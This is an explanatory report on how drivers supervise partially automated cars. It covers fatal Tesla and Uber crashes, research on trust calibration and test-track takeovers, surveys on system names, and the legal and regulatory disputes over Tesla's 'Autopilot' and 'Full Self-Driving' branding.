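The first American death to draw wide attention to partial automation happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A truck turned across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing the driver. The NTSB found that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and that the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

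The sensor measured turning force and might not have registered a light grip, so this figure does not show that his hands were off the wheel for the rest. In a later study of another Tesla model, IIHS found that about half of the attention warnings came when the driver had a hand on the wheel. The stronger evidence of inattention at Williston is that the driver did not respond to a truck he had time to see. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Tesla's design had let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods.

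In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and steered into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit lane. It sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The NTSB concluded that he had not reacted because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and was relying too much on Autopilot.

The driver had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, and records from the car supported this. He knew about the fault but evidently did not keep watching for it on his familiar commute. Ignorance of what a system can do, a common explanation for overreliance, does not fit this crash well.

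Reagan told IIHS in 2020 that investigators had found driver disengagement to be a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash his group had seen them examine. These crashes are weak evidence of how often drivers disengage, because there is rarely anything to investigate when a driver corrects the car in time.

### When supervising is a paid job

On the evening of 18 March 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software and employed an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and step in when necessary. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing, when the car hit her at about 39 mph.

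The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as one or correctly predicted her path. Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, so avoiding the crash depended on the operator. The NTSB found that the operator had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

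Unlike an ordinary owner, the operator was trained and paid to stay attentive. Uber prohibited phone use and recorded her on camera, though managers rarely reviewed operators' recordings. She also worked alone, because Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn, and she drove a set route repeatedly at night in a car that seldom required her to intervene. Vigilance research would predict that these conditions make it harder to stay attentive.

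The NTSB found that the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also cited Uber's poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

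Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. When it resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also added a system that watched the operator and raised an alert immediately if their attention lapsed, so supervisors no longer had to find lapses by reviewing old footage. In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on how companies should select, train and oversee test drivers.

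A second operator can share the work and notice when the first is looking at a phone. But adding one costs more, and the two can come to rely on each other. Uber made its changes at the same time, so its experience cannot show which of them helped.

Companies that run driverless taxis have since used human monitors in different ways. Waymo has generally started in a new city with trained specialists behind the wheel and removed them later. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area that summer, Tesla's employees sat in the driver's seat.

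An employee in the driver's seat can steer around a hazard, while one in the passenger seat may be able to stop the car but has no wheel or pedals. Even with perfect attention, an employee would therefore prevent fewer crashes from the passenger seat. Both have to supervise a car that usually drives well, and they do it for a whole shift, far longer than most owners do in a day.

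## How trust forms and what it does to supervision

Few drivers know how their car's sensors and software work, and nobody can check everything the car does on a trip, so drivers rely partly on trust. Most trips contain nothing the car can't handle, which gives drivers good reason to trust it. But this trust can be too high for the rare situation in which the car needs help. In test-track experiments, it has led people to hit obstacles they were looking at.

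### Trusting a car the right amount

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) combines research on trust between people with research on trust in machines. It treats trust as an attitude shaped by the driver's beliefs about the car. This attitude affects whether the driver intends to rely on the car, and drivers usually act on that intention.

A driver's beliefs about the car may concern its performance, its process or its purpose. A driver who has watched the car hold its lane through a hundred bends knows something about its performance. One who knows that the cruise control may ignore stationary vehicles at high speed understands part of its process, or how it works. Its purpose is what the designers built it for, such as motorway driving. People also use one kind of belief to infer another. Someone who finds the steering smooth may conclude that the sensors are good, and then that they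 would detect a broken-down car.

Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fit a system well or badly:

- Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Too much trust is overtrust, and too little is distrust.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one car needs correcting every 50 miles and another every 5,000, a driver who trusts them about equally has poor resolution.
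- Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A driver might trust the steering but not the braking, or trust the car less while low sun is shining into its camera.

A driver can trust a car about the right amount on average but too much in roadworks and too little on an open motorway.

In their review *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the results of 127 studies into three kinds of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, so one buyer may switch on the steering assistance on the way home from the dealer while another leaves it off for a month. Situational trust depends on the circumstances and the driver's state, so the same person might trust the car on an empty road but take over among lorries in heavy rain. Learned trust comes from what the driver knows about the particular system. Some of it forms before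 the first drive, perhaps from an advertisement or a neighbour's praise, and the rest comes from using the car.

Lee and See cite evidence that a person's general tendency to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship develops. If the same is true of cars, a regular user's trust should depend mainly on how the car has driven so far.

### How uneventful miles raise trust

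A simple rule shows how experience could change trust:

$$T_{\text{next}} = T + a(E - T)$$

Here *T* is the driver's current trust, from 0 to 1, and *E* is how well the latest trip seemed to go, on the same scale. The weight *a* sets how far the trip moves the driver's trust towards *E*. The rule is an illustration, and the numbers below do not come from real drivers.

Suppose a driver starts with trust of 0.5, makes 20-mile trips and gives each one a weight of 0.1. Nothing goes wrong, so *E* is 1 every time. After the first trip, trust is 0.5 + 0.1(1 − 0.5) = 0.55. After the second, it is 0.55 + 0.1(1 − 0.55) = 0.595.

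| Trips | Miles | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.94 |

Now suppose that this car never brakes for a stationary vehicle at motorway speed, and that the driver comes up behind one about once in 10,000 miles. There is a 96% chance that this won't happen in the first 400 miles, in which case the 20 trips will be just as pleasant as in a car that always brakes for stationary vehicles. Because the rule uses only one number for both abilities, it treats these trips as evidence of how the car handles stationary vehicles, when they are only fair evidence of how well it keeps its lane.

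A driver with more specific trust would keep a separate *T* for stationary vehicles. After 400 miles, that *T* would still be 0.5, or whatever value the manual or the neighbour had led the driver to expect.

*E* also depends on what the driver notices. If the car drifts over a lane marking while the driver is reading a message, the trip still seems uneventful to the driver. Drivers who watch the road less therefore notice fewer of the errors that would lower their trust.

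One bad trip, with *E* at 0, would lower this driver's trust from 0.94 to 0.85, and nine good trips would restore it. In two simulator experiments on highly automated driving, *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that trust grew while the car drove without faults, fell after a malfunction and then recovered. Takeover requests, tested in one of the experiments, also lowered trust temporarily. But people who had learned beforehand why malfunctions might occur, and what the car would do, showed no such drop. The rule can reproduce this only if an expected fault counts as a less bad experience. It probably also needs a larger *a* for a frightening failure than for an uneventful trip.

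Regaining trust in the car after a fault makes sense only if the car would not repeat it in the same place.

### A model fitted to individual drivers

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a similar equation to data from people in a driving simulator. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the simple rule, it is

$$T_{k+1} = \alpha T_k + \beta d_k + \gamma$$

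The equation updates trust every second. The simple rule is equivalent to (1 − *a*)*T* + *aE*, so α corresponds to 1 − *a* and sets how much of the old trust carries over. The model uses the difficulty of the road, *d*, instead of the driver's experience of the car, with *d* equal to 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. It also adds a constant, γ, that lets trust rise or fall steadily over time.

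Perceived risk and mental workload follow equations of the same form. Each person has a threshold for each of the three states, and the model predicts that they will use the automation if their trust or workload is above its threshold or their perceived risk is below its threshold. The model is a "hybrid" because the mental states vary continuously while the automation is either on or off.

The data came from 16 people aged 19 to 31, who each made one continuous drive through a simulated city. The simulation paused at junctions so they could rate their trust, risk and workload. They could switch the automation on and off as they liked. The simulated car was at Level 3, but participants were told to pay attention and always be ready to take over.

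On average, trust fell in construction zones, although the car handled every zone without error. For 13 of the 16 people, the model matched whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time. At least two of those 13 apparently never switched during the period analysed, which makes the result less impressive. For the seven people the model fitted best, Jeevanandam and Jain also refitted it to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. It was right more than 80% of the time for four of them and less than half the time for two.

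The automation never failed, so the data cannot show how a failure changes trust. They also provide little evidence about supervision, because reliance in the model means only that the automation is on. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) uses a broader definition for Level 3 cars, which also counts monitoring the driving less as reliance. The danger in a Level 2 car comes from this second kind of reliance.

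### Trust and where drivers look

Hergeth and colleagues (2016) compared people's ratings of their trust with their eye movements during highly automated driving. Those who trusted the car more monitored it less. Cai and colleagues cite this result as a possible reason some drivers keep watching the road while others often look away.

The link between trust and supervision could run in both directions, since drivers who seldom watch the road may miss the automation's mistakes that would have lowered their trust. An experiment can separate the two effects by changing trust first. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) did this by varying what people learned about the automation's trustworthiness before they drove. *Driver Conflict Response during Supervised Automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) cites the 2018 experiment as evidence that high trust leads to more collisions.

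Trust can draw drivers' eyes from the road. Volvo researchers tested whether making drivers look back would be enough to prevent the harm trust does.

### Eyes on the hazard, hands on the wheel

For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 whose special software steered precisely and kept a constant distance behind another car at up to 70 km/h. Two researchers rode along, one as a safety driver.

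About 30 minutes into a nearly faultless drive, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag. The drivers could glimpse it on a curve more than ten seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it until about three seconds before impact.

In the first experiment, researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it, and gave them no reminders to pay attention. More than a third looked away from the road or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a time. One person stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person steered before the car braked by itself.

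In the other two experiments, the car did nothing about the obstacle, and the researchers added safeguards. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual on the car's limitations and their duty to supervise, and got a warning if they looked away for too long. The 60 people in the third experiment had half an hour of training before their drives, most of them in a classroom. Trainers told them the car did not detect objects on the road and showed them videos of situations in which they would have to step in. Half of this group also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder after five seconds without contact.

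| Preparation and reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual; attention reminders | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training; attention reminders | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training; attention reminders | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Training; attention and hands-on reminders | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training; attention and hands-on reminders | Car | 15 | 5 |

The reminders made drivers look at the road more, and in the second experiment nobody looked away for longer than eight seconds. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle. In the hands-on groups, nine of the 30 drivers crashed, and seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before impact. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though with so few drivers in each, the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit from training or from holding the wheel.

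Many of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or realised too late that they needed to act. One said, "At first I thought, no it might handle this." Some trusted the car because it had kept its lane and its distance smoothly, but that does not show that it can detect a bag on the road.

Halfway through the second experiment, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Despite this fault, five of the 16 hit the bag fifteen minutes later. Their trust may have recovered by then, or they may have seen no connection between poor steering and a failure to avoid an obstacle.

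### Why seeing the hazard was not enough

Pipkorn and colleagues went back to the video of the 76 drivers and timed what each one did. In the last two seconds, all but one kept their eyes on the road throughout. The researchers also grouped the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Trust was high for 46 drivers, low for 26 and in between for four. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

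High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, typically seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the high-trust drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, and the low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before. A car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds between them. Some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel.

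An obstacle ahead appears to grow as the car approaches, and to grow faster as the gap closes. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake tolerate more of this growth before they act. Such drivers see the closing gap as the moment just before the car slows down.

A driver can learn that the car will not brake only by waiting, which uses up the time needed to respond. When the car in front swerved, the obstacle was about 60 metres away. After waiting two seconds, a driver would have had about 21 metres left, and stopping in that distance would have required nearly the hardest braking most cars can manage. Steering needs less room, and all 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle steered.

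Attention still mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Tivesten's group later found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the half-hour before. A driver has to see the hazard and understand in time that the car will not deal with it.

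*Hazard Perception in Manual and Hands-off Level 2 Driving* (2026) reports a similar delay in a simulator. People made their first manoeuvre significantly later when supervising a hands-off system than when driving manually, but there was little sign that they looked at the hazards any later.

The test track may have exaggerated the effect. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, with a safety driver behind them and no other traffic. Some of those who hit the bag said it probably would not have been dangerous, and two had decided not to intervene. People might also expect more of their employer's prototype than of a car they had bought.

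The researchers collected the trust ratings after the event, which also weakens them as evidence. Someone who has just swerved around a bag may conclude they can't have trusted the car much. The ratings therefore show an association but cannot prove that trust caused the crashes.

### Owners who treat the car as self-driving

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 regular users of partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three systems. Among Cadillac Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. None of the three systems could drive safely without constant supervision.

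With about 200 owners per system, the gap between 12% and 42% is unlikely to be due to chance. The design of the systems may explain part of it. Super Cruise was hands-free. ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel and let the driver adjust the steering without interrupting the system, which may have made it feel more like help with driving than a replacement for the driver. IIHS thought names and advertising probably contributed too.

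The owners also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and Autopilot owners tended to be younger. Both groups were mostly men, while ProPILOT Assist owners included about as many women as men. The full paper on the survey, *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems*, cautions that the results may therefore not apply to other drivers. People who already believed cars could drive themselves may have chosen the systems that seemed closest to doing so.

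The owners still held these views even though many told IIHS that they had needed to take over suddenly because the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they should not have been.

### Distrust and its costs

Low trust helped the drivers on the Volvo test track, because the car could not avoid the obstacle. Doubting a car's ability to do something it can't do is good calibration. Distrust means doubting what the car does well, and it can lead to disuse. Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the equipment's potential benefits.

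The updating rule shows how a driver could come to distrust a useful safety aid. Suppose a collision warning gives many false alarms and prevents one crash in ten years. Each false alarm is a bad experience (*E* = 0), so ten of them would lower trust from 0.5 to 0.17. The driver might well switch the warning off years before it would have prevented the crash. Frequent events again shape trust in a function that matters only in a rare one, but here they push trust too low.

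What a driver loses through disuse depends on the system. A driver who turns off emergency braking loses what may be the only protection left when they fail to react. A driver who doesn't use lane-centring on the motorway loses some comfort, but loses safety only if they are safer supervising the system than driving without it.

### When questionnaires fail to predict behaviour

Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's potential for complacency with a questionnaire about how readily they trust automation in general. High scores were meant to identify poor monitors, but when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores caught 53.4% of its failures and people with low scores caught only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what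 a system can do.

Trust in a particular car seems more informative, though it still leaves much unexplained. In the Volvo experiments, every low-trust driver avoided the crash, but so did 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers. Those 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Drivers who trust a car equally may differ in how closely they watch, how quickly they react or how dangerous the obstacle looks to them.

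People also use rating scales differently. Jeevanandam and Jain point out that a trust score of 0.6 means little without knowing the trust level at which that person switches the automation on. In their simulator, one participant's decisions to use the automation had no relationship to trust, perceived risk or workload that the model could capture.

Many questionnaires measure trust in the car as a whole, but a crash depends on what the driver expects the car to do in a particular situation. Researchers might learn more by asking drivers, before they set off, whether the car would brake for a stationary vehicle when travelling at 70 mph.

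## What customers are told about the system

Drivers have some idea of what a car can do before they first drive it. They may have got it from the system's name, an advertisement, a remark by the company's chief executive or a salesperson's demonstration. The owner's manual usually has the fullest account of the system's limits, but drivers don't have to read it before using the car.

Some carmakers charge for driver assistance by subscription, so they can also keep selling it after the customer has bought the car. Ford requires a subscription for hands-free BlueCruise, and Tesla typically charges $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD.

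### What a name suggests

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, studied what drivers infer from a system's name alone. In a nationally representative telephone survey in 2018, interviewers asked 2,005 drivers whether various activities would be safe with a system on. They asked each driver about two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random: Tesla's Autopilot, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Cadillac's Super Cruise, and Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist. The interviewers did not mention the brands or describe the systems.

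IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. People were also more likely to think they could safely read a book or send a text message with Autopilot on. Six percent thought a nap would be safe, compared with 3% for the other systems. Each name drew about 800 answers, so 6% is roughly 48 people. Some of them may not have taken the question seriously, but that should have affected all five names about equally.

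Because the names were assigned at random, the differences must come from the names and what people associated with them. But "Autopilot" was already famous in 2018, and some people would have recognised it as Tesla's and answered according to what they had heard about Tesla. The survey therefore does not isolate the effect of the word itself.

People also underestimated Super Cruise. It was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, yet at most a third of people thought it would be safe to let go of the wheel while using it.

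Greg Brannon of AAA, the American motoring organisation, told Fortune (2020) that a name that overstates a system's abilities "sets a context for a driver". He was leading an effort by AAA and other industry groups to agree on standard names. The survey supports the idea that names affect first impressions, but few respondents had driven a car with such a system, and none were observed driving one.

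### One car, two introductions

The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an on-road experiment with 90 drivers from around Washington, D.C., who had never driven a car with partial automation. Half learned about Cadillac's Super Cruise under the invented name "AutonoDrive", from materials that emphasised its abilities and convenience. The other half learned about the same system as "DriveAssist", from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Neither set of materials contained anything false or left out important safety information.

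After the training, the drivers answered a questionnaire. They then drove about 31 miles on a divided highway with a researcher in the passenger seat and answered many of the same questions again.

The introductions changed what people believed the system could do. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to think that it could detect a construction worker standing in the road or respond to a car moving into their lane from alongside, although both sets of materials had explicitly stated that it could do neither. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to do things such as talk on a phone while using the system. Many of these differences remained after the drive, and some grew.

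People in the AutonoDrive group also spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Super Cruise allows this, so it was not misuse, but it could delay a takeover. More worryingly, they were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. A car at 60 mph travels about 134 metres in that time.

The experiment cannot show how much of this came from the names, because the emphasis of the training changed with them. Researchers could separate the two by testing four groups, one for each combination of name and emphasis. Participants also only stated whether they were willing to use a phone, and few would have acted on that willingness with a researcher in the next seat.

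### Manuals and training

Tesla usually answers criticism of its marketing by saying that it tells drivers to pay attention. The Associated Press' *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* (2025) reports that the company has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* quotes the company's support page: "Under your supervision, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive your Tesla vehicle almost anywhere." A hopeful buyer may remember the promise that the car can drive almost anywhere more than the condition that the driver must supervise it.

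Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has often failed to mention that drivers must supervise the system. Landymore notes in *Tesla Tells Sleepy Drivers to Switch to Its Self-Driving Mode* that Musk regularly says the cars "drive themselves". Musk has also promised for years that a version needing no supervision is coming, which may encourage owners to think the current version hardly needs it.

The AAA Foundation's experiment is directly relevant to Tesla's defence. Its AutonoDrive group had read accurate statements of the system's limits, and many still misunderstood the system. An accurate warning does not necessarily correct the impression created by the rest of the material. Whether the company or the driver should be held responsible when a driver disregards a clear instruction is a separate legal question.

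Some manuals also leave out limits that drivers need to know about. The NTSB found that the manual for the Mach-Es in its two BlueCruise investigations told drivers that they were "responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times" and warned that the car might have trouble detecting vehicles without tail lights at night. But the manual also said that the collision warning and automatic braking worked for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. A driver who read that could reasonably expect the car to brake for a broken-down vehicle at 75 mph.

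A short lesson can fill some gaps in what drivers know about the system. In another study described by IIHS, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and said what its driver assistance was doing. Half of them first had a brief orientation to the dashboard symbols. Most of the untrained volunteers struggled to tell when lane-centring was inactive, while many of the trained ones got it right. But even trained volunteers often could not explain why lane-centring had stopped working. Most people in both groups were confused when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range.

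IIHS suggested that dealers could give buyers a similar orientation. A dealer orientation would miss people who buy the car used or borrow it, and a later update may change how the system behaves. A tutorial inside the car could reach more of these drivers, and Tesla's system in the Netherlands has one, followed by a quiz. The volunteers in the Mercedes study only watched videos, so their better answers do not show that a lesson makes people supervise more closely.

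### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's cars could not make such trips when the company published the claim.

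According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla argued in its first defence that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, concluded that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department accepted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving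 (Supervised)".

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. This went further than the California DMV had asked and gave buyers a reason to pay for FSD. On 17 February, the DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

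In a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla asked a California court to overturn the California DMV's ruling, saying it had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

The DMV's decision concerns what the advertising conveyed and does not show that the advertising changed how drivers behaved. It also does not establish whether adding "(Supervised)" corrects the impression that "Full Self-Driving" gives. Teoh's survey included neither version of the name, so it provides no evidence on that question.

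In a separate lawsuit, Tesla buyers have had trouble establishing what each customer saw. They say Tesla misled them by claiming that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. A trial judge let thousands of Californians sue together because they had probably seen this claim on Tesla's website. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court reversed that decision in October 2026 because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false. The buyers have since asked the full appeals court to step in, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

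In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign participants different introductions to the system, but an owner's beliefs may come from years of scattered headlines, videos and conversations that nobody recorded.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

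McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. They also sued Tesla, which turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued, among other things, that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla said that its technology had nothing to do with the crash and pointed out that McGee had admitted he was wrong to be distracted by his phone.

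In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives the damages:

| Part of the award | Amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims | about $129 million | about $43 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | about $329 million | about $243 million |

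Some news reports gave the larger total as the amount Tesla owed, but it includes the driver's share of the compensation.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that a company should not face punitive damages when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

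The verdict is weak evidence about the effect of a name. The jurors considered both how Tesla had marketed Autopilot and how the system worked, and their finding that Tesla was 33% responsible does not show how much weight they gave to each. Drivers also reach for dropped phones in cars with no automation. Still, the verdict shows that a jury may hold a carmaker partly responsible even when the driver admits fault, so a warning in the manual may not be enough to protect the company.

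### Rules on names outside the United States

European regulators have had more influence over Tesla's wording because Tesla needs their approval to offer the system. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version in April 2026 and stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Germany secured the October change to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in return for a promise to support quick approval across Europe, according to 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l'arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026). TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports that the new name also applies in Britain.

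Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve certain terms for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. It also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself. This offence matters because an advertisement can mislead without using a reserved term, for instance by showing a driver reading. The act had not fully taken effect by March 2026.

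China has relied more on instructions from its industry ministry. In April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, the ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and to make the limits clear. The ministry also approves car models for sale, so carmakers have good reason to comply before any case arises, whereas British prosecutors would have to prove an offence in court.

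Tesla now sells similar technology under a cautious name in Europe and an ambitious one in the United States. Comparing how closely owners in the two places watch the road would not isolate the effect of the name, because the European version is more restricted and the roads and drivers also differ.

### Advertising to older drivers

Tesla has promoted FSD as a way for older people to stay independent. In March 2026 it shared a video of an 87-year-old trying a Cybertruck, with the message that the system "can give you back your freedom". Its July video featured Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego who uses the system to run errands and visit her family. Musk has said that FSD "enables safer mobility for senior citizens".

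Osmonbekov gathered objections to this campaign in November 2026. Angel Reyes, a personal injury lawyer, said Tesla should not market the system as a solution for people who cannot drive safely without it. Brian White, also a personal injury lawyer, said slow reactions, poor eyesight or memory problems would make someone a poor backup for the software. He thought the adverts could expose Tesla to claims like the one in the Benavides case. Personal injury lawyers bring such claims, but Reyes and White's argument follows from what Level 2 requires of the driver.

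Osmonbekov also cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes involving right turns. They were also more often at fault in crashes at traffic signals, perhaps because of slower reactions or declining vision. Federal investigators are examining reports of FSD running red lights, so older drivers may have to correct the car at signals, where they are already more likely to make mistakes.

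The Iowa results concern crash risk among older drivers in general and do not show what happens when they use FSD. Many would drive even without it, and a car that steers and brakes competently might prevent more mistakes than it introduces. Giving up driving also makes life harder for people who live far from shops, family or public transport. Judging the system's effect on safety requires comparing older people who drive with it to similar people who drive without it. Tesla's videos cannot provide that comparison, since the company chose whom to show.

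### "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD"

In September 2025 a hacker who posts as greentheonly found new messages in version 2025.32.3 of Tesla's software. One was "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Another offered FSD's help after the car detected lane drift. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Now Recommends Sleepy Drivers Try FSD* (2025) reports that the messages seem to appear during manual driving. Landymore, citing WIRED, reports that owners began to see them on their screens that month.

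Tesla's FSD requires a driver who can spot its mistakes, but the car offers it just after detecting that the driver may be unable to spot them. Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at IIHS, told WIRED that taking away more of a drowsy driver's physical involvement "seems extremely counterproductive". Charlie Klauer, whose group at Virginia Tech has studied how drivers use Level 2 systems, agreed that giving a tired person less to do could backfire. The *Driver Drowsiness Warning* page of Tesla's owner's manual makes staying alert the driver's responsibility.

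In a September 2026 letter about sleeping Tesla drivers, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi raised the messages that suggest FSD to drivers. He was less concerned about suggesting it to an alert driver who drifts for a moment than to a drowsy one, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). He asked the government to reply by 30 September.

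The prompt may make a driver safer if they are going to carry on regardless, because a drowsy person who is steering can leave the road within seconds and FSD would probably keep the car in its lane. But stopping to rest would be safer still, and the reported wording does not suggest it. A driver who feels able to continue because the car is helping may stay on the road for another hour.

Steering assistance also hides one sign of drowsiness. Drifting across the lane can reveal that a driver is tired, but when the car is steering, it has to rely on other signs, such as the driver's eyes.

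The on-road studies that found no loss of arousal with automation are not conclusive, because they tested trained drivers on short trips. Researchers would need to compare drivers who are already tired with and without the automation, probably in a simulator, and measure whether the message makes people less likely to stop.

### When drivers already know the rule

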